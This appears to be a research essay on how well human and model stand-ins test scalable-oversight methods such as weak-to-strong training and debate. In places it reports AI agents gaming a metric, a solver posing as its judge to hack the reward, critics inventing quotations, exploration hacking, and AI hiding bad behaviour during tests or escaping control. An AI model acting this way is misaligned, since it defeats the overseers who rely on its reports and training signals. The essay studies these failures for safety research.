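Suppose a small model labels restaurant reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets the sarcastic ones wrong. The student model trained on these labels already understands sarcasm from reading a vast amount of text. It only has to learn which of the many things it knows about a review the experimenters want, and it may manage this despite a few wrong labels. But if it learns to predict the small model's labels, it will repeat the mistakes.

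Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the supervisor's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels, and *c* is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, and the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would score 0. The measure is unstable when *w* and *c* are close. Accuracies of 60%, 62% and 64% also give a PGR of 0.5, but a one-point error in *s* would change it to 0.25 or 0.75.

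The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the labels (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Passing the labels up through two models of intermediate size |
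| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations (10 to 20 points more) |

The last task is the closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

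When the gap between the student and its supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which the supervisors of a superhuman model would not have.

A small model also differs from a person in ways that probably make these results too optimistic. A future model trained on human writing will be good at predicting what people say, so it could easily learn to repeat a human supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. GPT-4's training did much less to teach it what mistakes a small language model makes. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. The students had also been trained on text by people who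 could do many of the tasks, whereas nobody has written down what a superhuman model would know.

Burns and colleagues examined the second difference by having an early image classifier supervise a later vision model that had never seen a labelled picture. The later model still did much better than its supervisor. For the first difference, they suggested checking whether results are similar when people supervise, for example by having eight-year-olds label data for the strongest models.

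The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes also matters in theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be *calibrated*, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The people in the COVID-19 experiment were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Replacing them with a better-calibrated model would make weak supervision look more effective than it is.

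### A high score from a small pair of models

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes an attempt to automate the search for better methods. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, reached 0.97 in five more days at a cost of about $18,000.

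Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, says that the weak model "stands in for humans". The PGR of 0.97 comes from one pair of small models and one kind of question, so it doesn't show that people could supervise a much more capable model with almost no loss. The best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code.

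Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example and uses the student's inclinations to correct doubtful labels. In Anthropic's production system, those inclinations were too weak to correct much. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the simple way they asked the model for its preferences, and they tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence against the approach.

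A high PGR does not prove that the student learned anything from its supervisor. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. Another agent ran the code that the student was supposed to assess. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but a legitimate method can also depend on patterns in one small model's errors. People would make different errors, and no person acted as the weak supervisor in this study. Repeating the test with labels from non-experts would show whether the methods still work when the supervisor makes human mistakes.

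### Model judges on nine sets of questions

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges on a scale that would have been impractical with people. Their experiments at Google DeepMind covered nine sets of questions and took about five million model calls. In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

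Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the answers. It compared less favourably with a judge answering the question alone.

| Type of task | What the judge saw | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an article | The question, but not the article | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Everything the debaters saw | Better for GPT-3.5, no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
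| Questions with images (Gemini Pro 1.5 only) | Everything the debaters saw | No significant difference |

Even on the articles, judges did best when they could read the text themselves. Debate only partly made up for not being able to read it.

For tasks with no hidden text, Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results from two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing from debate. An experimenter who uses a model judge therefore has to choose how weak it should be, and that choice can determine the result. Nobody knows which of these judges is most like a person facing an AGI-level system.

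Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system argue for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 88% of the article questions, 84% of the questions without hidden text and 71% of those with images. A lone consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the AI faced an opponent, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. As in sandwiching, this lowers accuracy unless judges correct wrong answers at a much higher rate than they reject right ones. When the AI is right 84% of the time, the first rate must be more than 5.25 times the second. Below that ratio, debate is worthwhile only if wrong answers do more harm than missed right ones, as they might in training, where accepting an error teaches the model to repeat it.

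Some of the judges' behaviour has no obvious human counterpart. Writing out their reasoning before deciding made them less accurate or had no effect, possibly because they relied on their own weak reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. The Gemini judges also underrated GPT-3.5 as a debater, perhaps because they favoured models of their own family. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions and seldom to judge arguments, so the mixed results could be due to the judges' lack of training in this task rather than a weakness of debate. They suggest repeating the study with human judges.

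### How often people and models reach the same verdict

Model judges agree with people fairly well on everyday comparisons, such as which of two chat replies is better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. In that work, model judges also favoured longer answers, their own writing and answers shown in a particular position.

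A model judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares the two using kappa, a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the PandaLM dataset, the best model judge scored 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people. On the Judge's Verdict dataset, the best model scored lower, at 0.620, but still above the 0.562 for people.

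Debates are harder to judge than chat replies. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same claims that people had judged, using the same procedures. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, but the two reached the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. They would have agreed 58% of the time even if their mistakes had been unrelated, because both were usually right.

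Each claim was either true or false, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Assuming that the three percentages cover the same debates, they imply roughly this breakdown:

| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 54% | 16% |
| **Person wrong** | 16% | 14% |

GPT-4o's judgments would have predicted people's average accuracy very well, but they would have been a poor guide to which debates mislead people. More than half of its mistakes were on claims that the person judged correctly. If developers train debaters against a model judge, the debaters may learn tricks that work only on the model, and developers may miss the tricks that work on people.

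In consultancy, GPT-4o agreed with people 52.2% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Both human and model judges still did better in debate than in consultancy. The advantage ranged from 10 points for people to 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was as accurate as people after a debate.

Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o more like their participants by giving it *personas*, descriptions that included each participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. The model's agreement with the participants rose to 64.7% in consultancy but slipped to 66.1% in debate. Its accuracy in debate rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. However, the personas made the model a worse imitation of the participants in debate, since half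 of these people doubted the scientific consensus and including their beliefs in the personas did not make the model less accurate.

### Judges who already know the answer

The debates that made people more accurate in the study by Carro and colleagues had mixed effects on models.

| Judge | Before → after debate, no assigned belief | Before → after debate, assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | |
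| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 51.51% → 52.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.27% → 50.75% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 53.79% → 60.86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 50.25% → 60.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 52.52% → 53.79% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not necessarily weaker AI supervisors. The middle column is poor evidence for that, because the models started at about 85% or higher. Their training data probably covered supersonic airliners and quantum computers, so the debate could teach them little and could mislead them about much of what they knew. GPT-5.2 gained 5.55 of a possible 15.15 points (37%), while people gained 16.3 of 58.7 (28%), so GPT-5.2 benefited more as a share of the available improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068), and it still finished 21 points above the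 human judges.

The last column shows the results of an attempt to remove this head start. Carro and colleagues instructed each model to hold a true general belief in half of the judgments and a false one in the other half, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This lowered the models' initial accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 7 and 10 points, and made little difference to the other three models. People still gained more, although they also started about ten points lower.

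The starting averages are now similar, but the scores behind them are very different. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% with the false one. Its 52% average came from mostly giving the answer that its instructions implied, not from doubt about half the questions.

GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose by only one point because two large changes nearly cancelled out. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, so with the true belief it must have risen from about 86% to 99%. This means GPT-5.2 answered in line with its assigned belief about 85% of the time before the debate and 97% afterwards. Perhaps the arguments strengthened the assigned belief, as arguments sometimes do with people, or gave the model more material for playing its part. The instructions told models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it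 if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. Gemini 2.5 Pro did revise some of its answers, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Assigning beliefs thus makes the starting scores comparable, but models and people still differ as judges. A model assigned the belief that supersonic aircraft never existed still has the information that they did, while a person who holds that belief does not. Carro and colleagues tried to induce beliefs more deeply in three small open models by altering their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. After a debate, these models lost between 8 and 11 points on average, whichever method induced the belief. But all three had also lost accuracy with no assigned belief, so they may have been too weak to follow the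 arguments. One of them was Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had matched people on COVID-19 claims.

Comparisons between people and models would be fairer on questions for which neither has the answer beforehand. Debates about a hidden story meet this condition, and in Khan and colleagues' experiment, people judged them correctly more often than models did. GPT-4o was as accurate as people on COVID-19 and 27 points more accurate on unfamiliar technology. A model judge can therefore be worse than people, equal to them or better, depending largely on what information it had beforehand. An experimenter who measures each judge's accuracy before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, can at least see which of these cases applies.

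Prior knowledge can also hide the difference between two formats. Without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell in both formats, to 79.0% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy. A researcher using only this judge would have had no clear reason to prefer debate, although human judges improved in debate and not in consultancy.

### Panels of people and panels of copies

Combining several judges' votes helped people more than models. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among human judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority's accuracy did not change significantly (50.5% to 53.8%), and seven copies did not do significantly better than three.

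Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct. In these panels most of the copies also had the same assigned belief, so the vote often preserved the majority's error. When the copies had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Those in the minority tended to give in, whether or not they were right.

Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each judge also had a different persona, so the benefit may not come from the mixture of models. Carro and colleagues call their findings on panels preliminary. Still, a researcher can't learn how a human jury would decide by running the same model twelve times.

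### When a model judge is enough

If developers plan to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, the model judge is the actual component rather than a stand-in, and a test with that model directly measures how well it judges. Claude Sonnet 4's losses after debate are then a reason for caution about using it as a supervisor, even if they reveal little about people.

Model judges are also useful for finding faults in a procedure. If debaters invent quotations or never answer each other, researchers will see it in the transcripts of a few thousand cheap debates. Using model judges, Kenton and colleagues could test the number of rounds, the order of speeches and choosing the best of several drafts, and found that none of them changed accuracy much. Researchers with a small budget for human judges can reasonably spend it on other questions first.

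Using model judges to rank formats requires more caution. Debate beat consultancy with nearly every judge in these studies, human or model, so a study with a model judge would usually have ranked the two correctly. But it would have estimated the size of debate's advantage poorly, and with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge it would have missed the advantage.

Models can't yet replace people in tests of how accurate people will be, which arguments will mislead them, or whether they will give up a mistaken belief. Reliably telling 60% accuracy from 70% takes about 350 independent judgments per format, by a standard calculation. At 11 minutes per judgment, people would need about 130 hours to compare two formats. That is too long to repeat for each of a hundred variants, but practical for the two that did best with a model judge.

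## How far results carry to AGI-level systems

Human debaters, lay supervisors and model judges differ from the components they stand in for. Some differences make a technique look better than it would with an AGI-level system, and others make it look worse. The table below uses an all-human debate as an example. The test is *too favourable* if judges do better in it than they would with AGI-level debaters, and *too harsh* if they do worse.

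| How an AGI-level debater differs from a person | Likely bias in the all-human test |
|---|---|
| It may be far ahead of people in one skill and level with them in another | Either way, depending on which side of the debate needs that skill |
| It has no reluctance to lie that training cannot remove, and plenty of practice | Too favourable, because the human liar is weak |
| It writes much faster and can run as many copies | Too favourable if debaters may write at length, too harsh on rules that rely on copies |
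| It may use concepts that no person has | Probably too favourable, because people can eventually explain their ideas to each other |
| It finds its strategies through training | Too favourable if training mostly finds better lies, too harsh if it mostly finds better honest arguments |

There is now good evidence about speed and training, some about lying, and almost none about unfamiliar concepts.

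### Persuasion beyond the best human debaters

In text conversations, champion debaters are no longer the most persuasive debaters an experimenter could use. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with a person or an AI system that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

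The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Further practice did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average.

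The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human message length and speed. Without those limits, it had written 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken 95 seconds.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the researchers think the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the coached debaters were just as persuasive with about five claims. Accuracy seems to have mattered less, since a persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

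In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Many debate experiments limit each speech to about a hundred words, which removes much of the AI's advantage. Results from human debaters should therefore carry over better to formats with strict length limits than to formats without them. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but this doesn't help in debate, because the judge decides as soon as the debate ends.

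These conversations also lacked an opponent. In a debate, another AI system would argue the other side, writing just as fast, and the questions would have right answers. The experiments show that human liars are a poor guide to how persuasive an AI liar can be, but they don't show how much of that persuasiveness an equally capable honest debater would cancel out.

### Strategies that training finds

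People improve at debating by thinking about what went wrong, whereas a model in reinforcement learning tries many responses, and training strengthens whichever ones earn a reward, whether or not a person would have thought of them. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that a model judge became more accurate when debaters were trained against each other to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain.

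By 2026, researchers were training models that had to find the answers themselves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used competition-style mathematics problems and a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward. The model being trained acted as both a solver, which answered the problem, and a critic, which attacked the solution. A weaker model, which did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

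For comparison, they trained the solver without a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the answers first rose and then fell, which is an example of *reward hacking*. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

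With the critic, the judge stayed reliable and the answers stayed accurate.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first and last rows, or about 45%. That gain is small and rests on eight training runs, only one of them for the last row. Kenton and colleagues reasonably give more weight to the fact that accuracy lasted as training continued, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

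The critic was under the same pressure as the solver. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge.

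When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution and made false accusations in bold type and capital letters. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, although the solver's replies were just as aggressive. A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. The model's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

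A human judge would probably notice a debater posing as the judge, but the example still shows that training can find a trick that has nothing to do with the question and works on nearly every question. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If human weaknesses are as general, a debater that finds one in training could use it on almost any question.

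### Instructions, incentives and reluctance to lie

The same experiments offer some evidence about reluctance. Kenton and colleagues instructed one critic to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. They told another to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both attacked nearly everything and quibbled over the wording of problems. The first critic had often conceded early in training, but it received no reward for doing so.

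A person with the same instructions might keep conceding and accept lower pay, which makes the results of all-human tests too favourable. Paying people more to win reduces this bias, but nobody knows whether it removes the bias entirely.

Training can also favour honesty. In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, since correct answers won more often. The researchers acknowledge that this was a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a tendency the model has learned. But the result supports the central idea of debate, that training pushes debaters towards whichever strategy wins. Experiments in which people play the debaters cannot show which strategy that will be.

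### Knowing an answer and getting it across

An AGI-level system may not have the same balance of abilities as a person. It might be superhuman at finding errors but only fair at explaining them. Kenton and colleagues saw a small version of this when they trained a critic with access to the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

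Many human experts have taught or written for beginners, so if AI systems improve faster at finding the truth than at explaining it, all-human debates will overestimate how often the honest side gets its point across. If AI systems become better teachers than any person, the debates will underestimate it. Experimenters could measure the two skills separately in each new model to see which is happening.

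*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for a broad audience, imagines AI systems that reason with concepts people could not understand even after centuries of effort. Human stand-ins cannot reproduce this, because any concept an expert uses is one that a person has learned and that a layperson could in principle learn too. The closest evidence comes from experts who could not put their intuitions into words, as in the early physics debates, where the honest side often did poorly.

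If an honest debater cannot explain the concept that settles a question in terms the judge understands, the judge has to rely on whatever both debaters can express. A technique that always names a winner might then reward the wrong side, and one that can decline to answer would be less useful.

### What stays the same when the machine changes

Most of these differences concern the debaters, but in versions of debate with a human judge, the judge will still be a person. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment depends largely on people, because human judgments enter at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing finished systems. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-dependent judgments, disputed values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise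 to check the work.

A better model does not remove distortions in human judgment, so what researchers learn about them now should stay useful. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples from decades of psychology. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, and they often stop searching once they find something good enough. The proposal says that these distortions also affect the feedback developers use to train AI systems, but that researchers have rarely studied them in judgments of open-ended text.

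This is a good reason to run experiments with human judges even when the debaters are imperfect stand-ins. But the judge's performance also depends on what the debaters present. Someone who can weigh five claims in a conversation may lose track of 37. The workshop proposal also asks how dealing with AI systems alters people's values, which would change how they judge over time.

Systematic errors are the most dangerous kind. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), which argues that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The difference between systematic and random errors is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose judges get 99% of small questions right. If the other 1% are random slips, a liar can't plan around them. But suppose every judge gets the same 1% wrong. A liar who can rest a false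 argument on any one of *n* small questions, and who has learned to recognise the judges' blind spots, will find at least one with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

The last column of the table assumes a majority vote among three judges whose blind spots are unrelated.

| Questions the liar can choose from | Chance of a blind spot, if judges share them | Chance of a blind spot, if three judges' are unrelated |
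|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 26% |

A test on randomly chosen questions would show 99% accuracy in every row of the middle column. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have this limitation, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for claims that judges get wrong. Diverse juries help a great deal in this calculation, but they still fail often when the liar can choose from a thousand questions, and real people's blind spots are probably related.

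Experiments with people can find these errors if someone tries to exploit them. Researchers could train model debaters, collect the arguments that most often win for the wrong side, and test which ones also mislead people.

### What a safety case needs from human judgments

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. Developers train the system with prover-estimator debate and keep training it on its work while it is in use. Stand-in experiments are much more relevant to some of the sketch's four claims than to others.

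| Claim | What a stand-in experiment could add |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best play | Almost nothing from people, who do not go through the training |
| Debaters who play that well make mistakes in only a small share of cases | Whether people judge the final small questions correctly, and which lies fool them |
| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | Little, because this depends on how the model changes |
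| The setting can tolerate that many errors | How much damage skilled people could do in the system's position |

The second claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call good human input. People's judgments, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people would have to answer. To make this easier, the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, because the researchers expect less systematic bias in people's answers to technical questions. An experiment that directly supports the claim would therefore need to use small technical questions about AI research and let dishonest debaters choose the questions most likely to mislead. Experiments with questions about science fiction or COVID-19 provide only indirect evidence.

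Discarding doubtful verdicts would help, but perhaps not enough. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but they discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts. Their judges were deciding whole debates, which is harder than deciding the small question at the end of one.

Testing the first claim requires models rather than human stand-ins. A debater might avoid trying a strategy that training would reward, so that training cannot strengthen it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One suggestion is to train the critic further while the other debater stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not hiding a weakness. Kenton and colleagues ran a related check by pairing solvers and critics from different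 points in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after roughly the first 25% of training, and the solver after about 40%. Guan and Hou also tested prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning in *When Debate Fails*.

The fourth claim requires a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions cannot do much harm. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do and *k* the number of decisions before developers retrain the system. Then ρ × *k* must be small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can waste at most 0.01% of a project's value and developers retrain the system every 100 decisions, a system that turned bad could waste at most 1% before the next retraining. This calculation fails if a single decision could let the system escape its isolated data centre.

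People can help test that limit by playing a saboteur with the same access. They would be a weaker test of the sketch's second copy of the system, which runs no code and only advises researchers. That copy can influence the world only through persuasion, and AI systems are already better than human experts at persuading people by text.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could yet make a strong argument along these lines. Experiments with human judges could strengthen one part of it, but even a perfect result would leave the first and third claims unsupported.

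### Whether only the real system is informative

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls present research informative and important "up to a point", but gives two reasons to doubt how much tests without an AGI-level system can reveal about one. It says that studying weak systems to learn about strong ones is like studying human medicine using only mice, and that preparing for systems far beyond people is like preparing for a first contact with extraterrestrials.

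The essay's other two problems are reasons against waiting for the real system. A capable system might hide its bad behaviour during tests, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his doping. Or it might behave well while people control it and change once they no longer do, like the daughters in *King Lear*. A test of the real system would then also differ from real use in a way that matters. If any such difference made a test worthless, no test of an AGI-level system could be informative either. Whichever system they test, researchers have to ask which differences from real use would change the result.

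The mice problem has also eased since the essay appeared. It was then unclear whether AI systems could learn to deceive their supervisors even if researchers tried to train them to. Critic models now learn to invent quotations when rewarded only for winning. The essay said the problem would probably be temporary, but warned that companies might have little time to study deceptive systems before deploying them widely. That short window makes early evidence more valuable, even when it is weak.

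For systems far more capable than people, nobody can say how much using human stand-ins biases the results, because nobody can list all the ways in which those systems would differ from a human debater. For systems only slightly more capable than experts, which Buhl and colleagues have in mind, the differences are easier to identify, and researchers can test several of them on existing models. Success with stand-ins is therefore a reason to continue with a technique, but not to rely on it.

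### A checklist applied to one experiment

Readers can judge how far a result carries only if the researchers report what stand-in they used and how it differs from the component it replaces. Six entries cover most of this: the target component, the stand-in, the properties they share, the properties the stand-in lacks, the likely direction of bias, and a later check.

In an invented experiment, two security engineers debate whether a piece of code has a flaw that an attacker could use. Programmers with no security training judge 200 debates and are right in 85% of them, compared with 70% when they hear from one consultant instead. Both the debaters and the judges are stand-ins, so each group needs its own entries.

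| | Debaters | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Target component** | An AI system that knows more about security than any person | The company's best security engineers |
| **Stand-in** | Twelve security engineers, who earn a bonus for each win | Sixty programmers with no security training |
| **Shared properties** | They know more than the judge, can quote the code and have 150 words per turn | They can read code but seldom find the flaw alone |
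| **Missing properties** | Thousands of practice games, no reluctance to lie, knowledge of flaws that nobody has described | Expert knowledge of security |
| **Direction of bias** | Probably too favourable, because the liars are weak; too harsh if the honest engineers miss good arguments | Too harsh if experts follow the arguments better; too favourable if the AI system is further ahead of them than the engineers are of the programmers |
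| **Later check** | Train model debaters and show their most successful lies to new human judges | Repeat the debates with security engineers as judges and stronger debaters |

The word limit counts as one of the shared properties because it removes much of an AI system's speed advantage. If the developers later drop the limit, they can no longer count on this similarity.

The direction of bias is a prediction that the later check should be able to disprove. The researchers could state in advance that the result has failed to transfer if judges' accuracy against the trained debaters' lies falls to 70% or below. Each lie should appear with the best reply a trained honest debater can give, or the check will put the honest side at a disadvantage. The new judges have to be people, because a model judge can match people's average accuracy and still make different mistakes.

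Suppose the new judges are right 74% of the time. With 200 judgments in each test, chance would not easily explain the fall from 85%. The engineers were not good enough at lying, as the researchers predicted, and the first test overstated accuracy by roughly 11 points for these debaters. If accuracy instead rises to 90%, the honest engineers may have been the weaker side, and the researchers would have to correct the entry for bias before relying on it for the next model.
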